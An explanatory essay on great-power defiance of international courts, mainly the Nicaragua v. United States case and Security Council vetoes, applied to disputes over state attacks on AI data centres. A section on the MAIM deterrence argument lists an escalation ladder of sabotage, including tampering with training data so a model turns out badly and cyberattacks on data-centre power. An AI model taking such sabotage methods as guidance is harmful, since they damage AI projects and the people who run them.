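# Great-power defiance of international courts, and what it means for disputes over strikes on AI facilities

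## How international courts get power over states, and why attacks on AI facilities raise the question

International courts decide legal disputes between states, and their power over a state comes from that state's consent. The best known is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Powerful states have defied it and similar tribunals several times. The United States stopped taking part in a case that Nicaragua brought in the 1980s, and later ended a treaty with Iran after Iran sued under it. China declared a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea void. Russia ignored a 2022 order to halt its invasion of Ukraine. Defiance here means open refusal, whether a state stays away from the court, withdraws its consent, declares the ruling void or ignores it. The great powers are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China,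 France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The same problem would arise if one state attacked another's AI facility, meaning a data centre, computing cluster or laboratory that trains or runs advanced AI. The victim might well want to sue in an international court, but its ability to do so would depend first on the rules of consent.

### Four ways to consent

The UN Charter established the ICJ in 1945. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms. All 193 UN members have access to the Court because they are parties to its Statute, the treaty that governs its work. But the Court has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a particular case, only if both sides have consented. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), a joint work of seven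 governments, describes four ways to consent.

In a **special agreement**, two states that already have a dispute sign a short treaty that defines it and refers it to the Court. Burkina Faso and Niger did this over a stretch of their frontier. By 2014, about 17 cases had reached the Court this way, some 15 per cent of the total, and most of them concerned territory or boundaries. Because both governments want a ruling, they rarely contest jurisdiction. A state that has just bombed a rival's data centre seems unlikely to sign such an agreement.

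Many treaties on subjects other than dispute settlement contain a **compromissory clause**, an article that sends disputes about the treaty to a court. A state consents when it joins the treaty, often years before any dispute. For example, Article 22 of the convention against racial discrimination lets any party to a dispute about the convention take it to the ICJ if negotiation and the convention's own procedures have failed. More than 300 treaties give the Court jurisdiction in this way, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?*. Such a clause was the only basis for jurisdiction invoked in 38 per cent of cases since 1946, according to *The International Court of Justice*, a presentation by one of the Court's legal officers (Bonini, 2026).

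A court whose jurisdiction comes from a treaty on racial discrimination can decide only whether the respondent broke that treaty. A state whose real complaint is an armed attack must therefore find a treaty that both countries have joined, that has a jurisdiction clause without a relevant reservation, and that the attack arguably violated.

A state may make an **optional-clause declaration** under Article 36(2) of the Statute, accepting in advance all suits by other states that have accepted the same obligation. These suits can concern "any question of international law", including whether a use of force was unlawful. Lawyers call this accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, although each state chooses whether to accept it and may attach reservations, which are conditions that exclude some disputes.

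Declarations vary a good deal. Iceland's two-sentence declaration, which the UN circulated in *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2026), accepts jurisdiction until Iceland gives notice otherwise and keeps disputes about the law of the sea within the limits of the UN convention on that subject. Romania's 2015 declaration excludes any dispute connected with hostilities, armed conflict or self-defence, which would rule out almost any case about a military strike. Because acceptance is reciprocal, a state that Romania sued could invoke the same exclusion, so Romania would struggle to use the optional clause even if it were the victim of a strike.

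**Acceptance after the suit.** A state may also sue a government that has not yet accepted the Court's jurisdiction over the dispute. Under Article 38(5) of the Court's Rules, the Court forwards the application to that government and can do nothing more unless it consents. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs counted that applicants had tried this in about a tenth of all cases by 2014 and had succeeded twice. Both times France consented, in suits brought by the Republic of the Congo and by Djibouti over criminal proceedings.

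In a more recent attempt, Mali filed an application against Algeria in September 2025, alleging that Algerian forces had committed an act of aggression by destroying a Malian military reconnaissance drone over Malian territory. The Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) explained that because Mali relied on Article 38(5), the Court sent the application to Algeria but did not enter the case on its list. Although aggression is among the gravest allegations one state can make against another, the case will not count as pending unless Algeria consents.

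### Where the great powers stand

Iceland's declaration of 26 February 2026 brought the number of states that accept compulsory jurisdiction to 75, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026). That is about two-fifths of the UN's members and includes only one of the five great powers. The positions below come from the notes to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

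| State | Optional-clause declaration |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force; the current text dates from February 2017 and has six reservations |
| France | None; it gave notice in January 1974 that it was ending its 1966 declaration |
| United States | None; it gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its 1946 declaration |
| China | None; in December 1972 the People's Republic refused to recognise the declaration that the Republic of China had made in 1946 |
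| Russia | None on the list, either current or lapsed |

British officials emphasise that Britain is an exception among the great powers because it accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. Langrish, the UK's legal adviser, cited that acceptance as proof of British support for the court in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*, a statement to the General Assembly. But the acceptance excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, and most disputes about nuclear weapons. It also requires a state to give six months' written notice before it sues, while Britain reserves the right to add new reservations with immediate effect. Britain may therefore use the notice period to exclude the case. Canada adopted a similar notice requirement in 2023, and Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, judged that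 Canada's reservations together amount to an effective withdrawal. On paper, much of that criticism also applies to Britain.

The four great powers without a declaration can still be sued at the Court under treaties they have joined that contain compromissory clauses, which let the Court hear disputes about the treaty. Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, and Iran sued the United States under a 1955 treaty of friendship. The lack of a declaration does protect them from a general suit, in which a state could challenge an attack as unlawful without having to show that it breached one of these treaties.

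### Arbitral tribunals and the International Criminal Court

States can also take a dispute to an arbitral tribunal instead of the ICJ. The tribunal is a panel set up for that one case, and its decision, called the award, binds them. ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, points out that arbitration requires consent just as the ICJ does. Here too, a state may consent in advance by joining a treaty. The most important example is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), whose Annex VII provides for compulsory arbitration. Ukraine began an Annex VII case against Russia in 2016 over coastal rights in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait, and the tribunal issued its award in April 2026.

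Many of these tribunals use the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also in The Hague, which supplies them with a registry, staff and hearing rooms. Despite its name, it has no standing bench of judges that hears every case. It administered 251 cases in 2025 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, such as a general or a minister, for the gravest international crimes. It does not decide disputes between governments. It too has faced hostility from great powers. Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, told the General Assembly that the United States had imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution on 9 October 2026, and that a Moscow court had sentenced nine of the ICC's elected officials the previous December. Both states object to the ICC's prosecutions. Different legal questions arise when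 a state loses a lawsuit to another state or refuses to take part in one.

### What happens once a case begins

A contested case usually has two stages. The judges first decide whether they have jurisdiction, and then turn to the merits, the question of who is right. If they find no jurisdiction, the case ends without a ruling on whether the respondent broke the law, even if the breach was flagrant. The stages can be years apart. In Guyana's case against Venezuela over their land boundary, the ICJ ruled in December 2020 that it had jurisdiction and finished hearing arguments on the merits in May 2026.

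Because cases take so long, a party can ask for provisional measures, an emergency order to prevent imminent and irreparable damage while the case continues. The judges need only find that they appear to have jurisdiction, so they may issue a binding order long before they decide whether they actually do. The judgment at the end of the case is final and cannot be appealed.

An advisory opinion is the ICJ's answer to a legal question from the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body. No state has to consent, since formally no state is on trial, but the opinion does not bind anyone.

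A state cannot stop a case against it by refusing to take part. Under Article 53 of the Statute, when one party fails to appear or to defend itself, the other may ask the Court to decide in its favour. The judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and in law, whereas a domestic court might rule for the claimant by default. This means the judges have to work out the absent state's best arguments themselves. Arbitrators also proceed when a party is absent. In April 2026 a tribunal held a three-day hearing in Pakistan's case against India over the Indus rivers, although India did not attend.

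Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. The obligation binds only the parties to that case, and the court has no police to enforce it. A winning state may turn to the Security Council under Article 94(2), but each great power has a veto there. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, states "usually make every effort to comply". That may be a fair description of neighbours who both asked for a ruling on their boundary, but it is much harder to support for a great power that never wanted to be in court.

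### Why anyone is discussing attacks on AI facilities

The basic law on attacks is in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

Attacks on AI facilities became part of this discussion largely through an argument about deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, considers what rivals would do if one state raced to build superintelligence. It uses the term for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The racing state might use such a system to dominate everyone else, or might lose control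 of it, which could endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. The paper names this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and says it "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a model turns out badly, then open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally wider hostilities. They present this mainly as a description of how states would deter one another, and they call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". But they also recommend ways to keep the standoff stable. They suggest that states improve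 their ability to disable rival projects by cyberattack, so that they need not resort to missiles. They also propose inspections, clearer signals about escalation, and siting data centres far from cities. Physical attacks are no longer only theoretical, since drones damaged Amazon data centres in 2026.

A state that acted on this logic would be in an awkward legal position, because Article 51 permits self-defence if an armed attack "occurs", and the state would be striking before any attack had reached it, to prevent a danger that might never materialise. Lawyers could also argue over whether a covert operation that spoils a training run counts as force at all. Courts exist to settle such questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a merit of MAIM that it can stabilise relations without lengthy treaty negotiations, and without a treaty there is no compromissory clause to give a court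 jurisdiction.

If a great power struck an AI facility in another country, would any court have jurisdiction over the dispute? Could its judges establish the facts while they still mattered? And would a ruling change what either government did next?

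## Leaving the courtroom and withdrawing consent: Nicaragua v. United States

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice ruled on covert US attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations. The United States tried to withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction three days before Nicaragua sued. It then spent seven months arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction, and withdrew from the case after losing that argument. The Court continued without it and ruled against it in June 1986. Much of what lawyers know about how late a state can leave, and what it gains by leaving, comes from this case.

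### The mines and the contras

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979 after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States sent aid at first, then cut it off in 1981, saying that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Opponents of the new government, many of them former members of Somoza's National Guard, formed armed groups known as the contras, which fought it from the borders with Honduras and Costa Rica. American support for the contras began in secret, but by December 1983 Congress was openly voting money for it. In its application to the International Court of Justice, Nicaragua quoted a statute that allowed the CIA and other agencies to spend up to $24 million on the operations in fiscal year 1984.

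Two Nicaraguan fishing boats hit mines at El Bluff on 25 February 1984, and in March mines at Corinto and Puerto Sandino damaged vessels including a Dutch dredger, a Panamanian ship and a Soviet tanker. In its judgment on the merits, the International Court of Justice (1986) found that the mines had closed the ports or restricted access to them for about two months. Nicaragua counted 12 vessels damaged or destroyed, 14 people wounded and two killed.

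Accounts differed on who had laid the mines. Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the largest contra group, swore in an affidavit that a CIA official had told him to claim responsibility for the mining on clandestine radio, although his group had played no part in it. On 10 April senators heard that President Reagan had approved a CIA plan for the mining, and the Senate voted the same day that no public money should pay for it. Reagan nevertheless told a television interviewer in May that Nicaraguan rebels had planted some "homemade mines".

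### Three days' notice

Nicaragua went first to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed its draft resolution on 4 April 1984. The American government evidently expected a lawsuit. The UN received the U.S. Department of State's *Letter to U.N. Secretary-General concerning Non-Applicability of Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1984) at 5.55 p.m. on Friday 6 April. In it, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the American optional-clause declaration of 1946 would no longer apply to disputes with any Central American state or arising from events in Central America. The change was to take effect at once and last two years, and Shultz presented it as a way to protect regional peace talks. Nicaragua filed its application on Monday 9 April.

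The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its declaration, which created a difficulty for Shultz. House Speaker Tip O'Neill complained that the administration had undermined "38 years of United States support for peaceful resolution of disputes", according to a report from that week in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

Nicaragua conceded that it could not use the optional clause if the letter had taken effect by 9 April. American lawyers argued that the letter had taken effect by then, for two reasons. First, they said that Shultz had modified the declaration without terminating it, so the notice period did not apply, and that every state has a sovereign right to modify its declaration until it is sued. Second, they appealed to reciprocity, arguing that because Nicaragua's own declaration had no notice period, Nicaragua could have withdrawn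 immediately and had no right to hold the United States to a stricter promise than its own.

The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, its jurisdiction judgment of 26 November 1984. The judges reasoned that a state may choose any notice period, including none, but the United States had promised six months and owed that notice to every other state in the system, whatever it called the change. Reciprocity lets a respondent rely on the applicant's reservations, but not on the formal rules for how long the applicant's declaration lasts or how it ends. The judges also doubted that Nicaragua could have ended its own declaration immediately. They thought that, as with treaties, a state must give reasonable notice before ending a declaration that has no end date, and that three days would not be reasonable.

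So Shultz failed because of what an earlier American government had promised, and he would have succeeded if its declaration had been drafted better. Under Britain's declaration, a foreign secretary could lawfully do what Shultz attempted, provided the letter arrived before the lawsuit.

### Had Nicaragua ever consented?

Only states that have accepted the optional clause can invoke it, so the United States also challenged Nicaragua's own acceptance, and it had much stronger grounds for this challenge.

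In 1929 Nicaragua signed the protocol that established the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, and declared that it accepted that court's compulsory jurisdiction unconditionally. The declaration would not become binding until Nicaragua ratified the protocol and deposited the ratification document with the League of Nations in Geneva. In November 1939 Nicaragua telegraphed that it had ratified the protocol and would send the document. The League had no record of receiving it, and one of its lawyers wrote to Nicaragua in 1942 to say so. Nicaragua's representative told the ICJ that his government's records were too scanty to establish whether the document had been sent. He suggested that, if it had, it might have been lost in a wartime attack on shipping.

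Article 36(5) of the ICJ's Statute transfers to the new court those old declarations that are "still in force". The United States argued that a declaration that had never bound anyone could not still be in force. The majority held that the declaration had been valid from the start, though not yet binding, and had never lapsed because Nicaragua set no end date. The French text, which covers declarations whose period has not yet expired, fits that reading better than the English does. Nicaragua supplied the missing step in 1945, when it ratified the UN Charter and so joined the new Statute.

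The majority also relied on what Nicaragua and others had done since. For nearly forty years the ICJ's yearbooks had listed Nicaragua among the states that accepted compulsory jurisdiction, often with a footnote about the missing document, and Nicaragua had never objected. The majority treated that silence as consent. The United States produced evidence that Nicaragua's foreign minister had told the American ambassador in 1943 that he had no record of anyone sending the document to Geneva. It also showed that in the 1950s, when Honduras was thinking of suing, a Nicaraguan ambassador had said he doubted his country was obliged to appear. The majority found this evidence insufficient and noted that Shultz's letter implied that Washington itself had thought Nicaragua could sue.

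The vote on this ground was eleven to five, with Judges Mosler, Oda, Ago, Schwebel and Jennings against. Their objection is understandable, because the Statute prescribes how states give their consent, and American lawyers had warned that if silence could count as consent, no state could be sure whether it was bound. The majority replied that Nicaragua's situation was "wholly unique", because the Court and the UN had announced year after year that the formality was complete. That reasoning limits the ruling's effect on other states, but the finding is still the least convincing part of the judgment.

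The case did not depend on the 1929 declaration, because Nicaragua had a second basis for jurisdiction, a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States. The treaty sent disputes about its terms to the Court if diplomacy failed to settle them. Nicaragua had left the treaty out of its application and raised it only in its first full written pleading. The United States objected to the late addition and pointed out that Nicaragua had never mentioned the treaty in negotiations. The judges thought it pointless to make Nicaragua file a new case. Mining a harbour plainly bore on the treaty's guarantee of free navigation, and the Court accepted the treaty as a basis for jurisdiction by fourteen votes to two. The majority included four of the five judges who had rejected the 1929 declaration.

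If those five had prevailed, Nicaragua would have had a much smaller case, about obstructed shipping and trade, and could not have asked the Court to rule on the unlawful use of force in general. Today, any state that sues a great power other than Britain against its will starts with a similarly limited case.

### Out of the courtroom, then out of the system

On 18 January 1985 the American representative told the Court that its ruling was "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law" and that the United States would take no further part in the case. According to This Day In History's *January 18*, the State Department called the case a "misuse of the court for political and propaganda purposes".

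The government had taken legal advice first. *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, contains a Justice Department memorandum written that month. The department advised that the president could leave the case, and that under American law he could also decline to comply at once with an adverse judgment, even if that breached Article 94 of the UN Charter. It expected Nicaragua to continue the case alone, and noted that the United States had done the same a few years earlier when Iran refused to appear in the case over the American hostages in Tehran.

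Nicaragua continued with the case after the United States withdrew. In September 1985 it presented five witnesses, including a former CIA officer. Nobody cross-examined them, but the judges asked them many questions. In its merits judgment, the International Court of Justice regretted the American absence more than it usually does, because the United States had taken part in the dispute over jurisdiction and left only after losing it. The judges said that by arguing about jurisdiction, the United States had acknowledged their power to decide the question, and that this power could not be limited to finding that they had no jurisdiction.

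After leaving the case, the United States also ended its consent to future ones. On 7 October 1985, after losing on jurisdiction, it gave notice to end its declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. This time it observed the six-month period, and its acceptance ended on 7 April 1986. The merits judgment came on 27 June 1986, more than eight months after the notice, so the common belief that the United States withdrew because it lost on the merits is mistaken. It had also given notice to end the friendship treaty on 1 May 1985, likewise after the jurisdiction ruling, and the treaty lapsed a year later.

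By the day of the judgment, neither basis of jurisdiction still existed, but this did not affect Nicaragua's case. Under a rule the Court laid down in *Nottebohm* in 1953, if consent exists on the day the applicant files, the respondent cannot stop the case by withdrawing consent later. A government that wants to be safe from a lawsuit over a planned attack must therefore end its consent, and wait out any notice period, before it gives the victim a reason to sue.

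### Judging force without the UN Charter

The Court had more trouble with a reservation that the Senate had added to the American declaration in 1946 than with Shultz's letter. The reservation excluded "disputes arising under a multilateral treaty" unless every party to the treaty that the decision would affect was also a party to the case. Nicaragua accused the United States of breaking the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States. El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica had joined both treaties, but none of them was a party to the case. The American lawyers saw the reservation as a sensible way to keep judges from settling only part of a dispute among several countries.

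In 1984 the judges postponed the question, saying they could not know which states their decision would affect until they had some idea of what it would be. By 1986 they could see that it would affect El Salvador whichever way they ruled. The United States justified its actions as collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping El Salvador to resist an armed attack by Nicaragua, so the Court would have to decide whether such an attack had occurred. The judges held by eleven votes to four that the reservation applied, even though the United States was no longer present to invoke it. They therefore could not decide whether the United States had broken either charter.

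Nicaragua had also relied on customary international law, the rules that arise when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. American lawyers argued that these claims merely paraphrased the treaty claims, so the reservation should bar them too. The Court answered that a customary rule survives when states write it into a treaty, so states that have joined the UN Charter still have a duty under custom not to use force against one another.

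The judges then worked out what custom required, drawing on General Assembly resolutions that states had supported and on both parties' view that the Charter's ban on force was also a rule of custom. They found that custom differed slightly from the Charter. For example, only the Charter obliges a state to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. The United States had made no such report, and the judges still took this as a sign that it had not really believed it was acting in self-defence.

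Judges Oda and Jennings objected that once the reservation applied, the Court could not rule on the same conduct under customary law. Their objection is fair, since the reservation protected the United States very little. But the senators had excluded disputes by legal source when they could have excluded them by subject, as Romania later did.

Because of this ruling, the victim of a strike can always invoke a rule on the use of force, whatever treaties the attacker has joined, but it will still need a basis for jurisdiction as broad as the American declaration of 1946.

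### What the Court held

The votes below come from the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 27 June 1986* (1986).

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| Collective self-defence did not justify the American actions | 12–3 |
| By training, arming, financing and supplying the contras, the United States broke the customary rule against intervention | 12–3 |
| Its direct attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base broke the customary rule against force | 12–3 |
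| By laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, it broke the rules on force, intervention, sovereignty and peaceful shipping | 12–3 |
| The mining also breached the 1956 friendship treaty | 14–1 |
| Its failure to warn shipping about the mines broke customary law | 14–1 |
| It must stop, and must pay reparation for its breaches of customary law | 12–3 |

Envío's *World Court Sides with Justice* (1986) reported from Managua that only the last of the judgment's sixteen decisions was unanimous. That decision reminded both countries of their duty to settle their disputes peacefully. The dissenters throughout were Judges Oda, Schwebel and Jennings.

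The Court distinguished armed attacks from less grave uses of force by their scale and effects, a distinction lawyers still use. Only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if they do as much damage as regular troops would. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, although it can still be an unlawful use of force.

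The judges held that the rule against **intervention** forbids a state from coercively interfering in matters another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. The Court found that funding the contras was by itself intervention but not a use of force, while arming and training them was both. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities, because Nicaragua had not proved that Americans controlled the operations in which they were committed.

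The Court rejected the American claim of collective self-defence for several reasons. The judges accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, but the evidence did not persuade them that a significant flow had continued afterwards, or that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for it at either time. Even a proven flow of arms would not have been an armed attack. The Court also required the victim to declare that it was under attack and to ask for help, and El Salvador had done so only in August 1984, long after the American operations began. The judges considered those operations unnecessary because El Salvador's army had already beaten back the rebels' main offensive in January 1981. The friendship treaty allowed each side to take measures necessary for its essential security, but the Court held that mining harbours was not one of them.

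These distinctions apply to covert action against AI facilities. If a government pays and equips a group that sabotages a rival's data centre, the Court's reasoning implies that the government has broken the law, quite possibly by using force unlawfully. But the rival may not respond with force unless the sabotage is grave enough to count as an armed attack. It may take proportionate countermeasures short of force, or sue if a court has jurisdiction.

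### The American case against judging the war

Some of the American complaints were about fairness, and a December 1984 draft of the withdrawal statement, held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, listed them. Only 43 of the UN's 159 members had accepted compulsory jurisdiction, most of them with substantial reservations. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to have accepted it, and eleven of the sixteen judges came from countries that had not. On the American reading of Nicaragua's 1929 declaration, Nicaragua could bring a case even though no country could have brought one against it.

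The Court answered that last charge by saying that Nicaragua would have had to appear if another state had sued it, and that the judges would probably have rejected any attempt to deny that obligation. The larger imbalance was real, but the system is voluntary, and a state that dislikes its exposure may leave after giving whatever notice it has promised. The imbalance was therefore a good argument for ending the declaration, as the United States soon did, but a poor one for disregarding it while it was still in force.

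The deeper American argument was that courts are unable to deal with an ongoing armed conflict. The lawyers took care not to say that the dispute was political and therefore beyond the law. They argued that a court needs facts that it can discover and prove, and that will not change while it deliberates, whereas a war changes every week. Warring parties also need continuing practical guidance, which judges cannot give. The lawyers added that the UN Charter assigns such situations to the Security Council, and that a state defending itself should not have to justify each step to a court while the fighting goes on. Earlier cases about the use of force, such as Britain's suit against Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, had concerned incidents that were over.

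The International Court of Justice rejected each of these objections. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and the Council and the Court had both dealt with the Tehran hostage crisis at the same time. The Charter calls self-defence a right, so judges can examine its legal side. The United States had itself brought seven cases to the Court in the 1950s over attacks on its military aircraft. If some facts could not be proved, the claims that depended on them would fail, but that was no reason to refuse the whole case in advance. The Court also would not assume that a state would disobey its judgment. All sixteen judges voted that the case was admissible, including Schwebel, the American judge, who had voted against jurisdiction on every ground.

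That settles whether the Court may hear such a case, but does less to address the practical worry. The merits judgment came more than 26 months after Nicaragua sued. It rested on events up to the end of the hearings in September 1985, although the judges knew from press reports that the fighting had since intensified.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice also considered whether judges can rule on claims of self-defence. It held that it could decide this case because the United States claimed to be responding to an armed attack that had already happened. Whether that attack had taken place was a question of fact, which the judges could decide without second-guessing anyone's military judgement. Nobody had raised the lawfulness of responding to an imminent attack, so the court did not rule on it. A strike on a data centre to prevent superintelligence would be harder to judge than a response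 to an imminent attack.

The draft statement also said that the best proof of Nicaragua's conduct was secret intelligence, which the United States would not show to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. The Court could reply that the party alleging a fact must prove it, and that much of this burden fell on Nicaragua. But the United States had to prove an armed attack on El Salvador, so it hurt its own defence by withholding intelligence and then leaving the case. The judges made some allowance for its absence. They treated the evidence of Nicaraguan ministers with great reserve where it favoured Nicaragua, and they consulted a State Department booklet about Nicaragua's activities that the United States had never formally submitted.

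Judge Schwebel thought the majority had still got the facts badly wrong. In a long dissent, he argued that Nicaragua had given the Salvadoran rebels arms, and also training, bases, communications and command posts on its soil, and that together these were equivalent to an armed attack. In his view, the United States could therefore lawfully use force against Nicaragua in El Salvador's defence. He accused Nicaragua's ministers of giving false testimony, and his colleagues of explaining away strong evidence, including admissions by Nicaragua's president and by the former CIA officer it had called as a witness. He did agree that the United States had broken the law by failing to warn ships about the mines.

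His account of the facts deserves to be taken seriously, especially since nobody was there to argue it. But it would not have changed the outcome unless the majority had also accepted his wider definition of an armed attack and overlooked how late El Salvador asked for help.

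## Enforcing a judgment through the Security Council: Article 94(2) and the veto

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, which had withdrawn from the proceedings and was still funding the contras. The only formal remedy the UN Charter offers a state in that position is an appeal to the Security Council. Nicaragua appealed twice that year, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution both times.

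### What Article 94(2) allows

The legal scholar Karin Oellers-Frahm points out that the Charter's drafters knew states, like individuals, do not always behave as they should. They included Article 94(2) for this reason. If a party "fails to perform the obligations incumbent upon it" under an ICJ judgment, the other party "may have recourse to the Security Council", which "may, if it deems ..." to put the judgment into effect.

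The winning state can therefore complain to the Security Council, but the Council does not have to act. The Covenant of the League of Nations was stricter on paper, providing that if a state failed to carry out a judgment, the League's Council "shall propose what steps should be taken". The Security Council has a wide choice of steps if it wants to act. Its recommendations are not binding, but UN members have promised to carry out its decisions, which could impose sanctions on the losing state or freeze its assets. Article 94(2) does not require the Council to find first that the failure to comply threatens international peace.

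Article 94(1) obliges states to comply with the Court's "decision", but Article 94(2) refers only to a "judgment". It is therefore doubtful whether a state can use Article 94(2) to enforce provisional measures, which a victim would want most in the first weeks after an attack.

In any event, the Council has never used the power, as Harvard Law School (2024) noted in a primer for countries elected to it.

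### Two drafts and two vetoes

President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua addressed the Council in person on 29 July 1986. Two days later, five non-aligned members (Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates) proposed a draft resolution that restated some general principles and, in its second paragraph, urgently called for full compliance with the judgment. The UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and fourth meeting* (1986) shows eleven votes in favour, one against, and abstentions by Britain, France and Thailand. The draft had more than the nine votes it needed, but it failed because the vote against was a veto by the United States.

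Vernon Walters, the American ambassador, said that the real issue was peace in Central America and that the judgment was a distraction from it. He expected the Sandinistas to present the resolution as an endorsement of everything they did. He also pointed out that Nicaragua had sued Honduras and Costa Rica at the ICJ that same week. In his view, those suits took matters away from the Contadora process, the regional peace talks sponsored by Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Venezuela. He made all these points before repeating that the Court had lacked jurisdiction.

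Nicaragua tried again in October, this time under Article 94. In *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*, Ambassador Astorga (1986) asked for an emergency meeting on American non-compliance. The same five countries sponsored the new draft, *Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and United Arab Emirates* (UN Security Council, 1986). Its preamble recalled that the Court itself settles disputes about its jurisdiction, and noted that the United States had gone on financing military activities against Nicaragua since the judgment. Beyond the preamble, the draft only called urgently for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed.

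The draft resolution contained no sanctions, deadline or sum of money, so it would have been little more than a reprimand even if the Council had adopted it. The United States vetoed it on 28 October, and the other fourteen members voted as they had in July.

Walters gave essentially the same reasons as before, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and eighteenth meeting* (1986). He added that no court could give itself jurisdiction where none existed, and complained that countries which did not accept compulsory jurisdiction were denouncing the United States for doing the same. That complaint was fair about the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and China, but it did not apply to Denmark, which had accepted compulsory jurisdiction without reservations and voted for both drafts. Walters also claimed that the draft would hurt the Contadora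 talks, which is hard to reconcile with the support that Venezuela, one of the four governments running them, gave to both drafts.

The abstainers are more revealing, because none of them said that the judgment was not binding:

- **Britain** called compliance "a clear Charter obligation" and did not challenge the October draft on legal grounds. But it thought Nicaragua presumptuous to demand that others obey the Charter when it fell short itself, and it said that Nicaragua had largely brought its troubles on itself.
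- **France** objected to what both drafts said about the judgment, in relation both to its substance and to the Court's role. It did not elaborate.
- **Thailand** had no instructions in July, since it had just held an election and had no new government. In October it said that the Council could act under Article 94(2) only after finding that a state had failed to comply, and that this was a legal question for which a political body was ill suited.

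Thailand's objection would be serious if compliance were unclear, for instance if a judgment ordered a state to prosecute someone and the state held a half-hearted trial. In July, a month after the ruling, even Denmark thought it premature to call for compliance. By October the objection had little force, because the Court had told the United States to stop supporting the contras in breach of international law and Congress had just approved another $100 million for them. Britain's objection was political. Article 94(2) leaves room for such objections because the Council does not have to act, so it may consider whatever it likes, including the winning state's own record.

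Nicaragua then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 3 November 1986 the Assembly urgently called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, in words close to those of the vetoed draft. The vote, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), was 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions. Only El Salvador and Israel joined the United States in opposition.

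### Should the United States have abstained?

The Charter's abstention rule might have changed the result. Article 27(3), which also creates the veto, provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The United States was plainly a party to this dispute, and if it had abstained, both drafts would have passed with more votes than they needed.

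At the October vote, nobody argued that the United States should abstain. The delegate of Democratic Yemen said that Nicaragua had sued in accordance with Chapter VI, but he did not draw that conclusion. Ghana, a sponsor of the draft, called the veto "legitimate". This mattered because a member has to raise the rule before the vote, according to *In Hindsight* (2014), a review of past practice by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that monitors the Council.

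If someone had invoked the abstention rule against the United States, American lawyers would have had a good textual reply. The rule, in Article 27(3), applies only to decisions under Chapter VI and one paragraph on regional arrangements. Article 94 is in Chapter XIV, which concerns the Court. If Article 94(2) gives the Council a separate power, decisions under it fall outside the abstention rule.

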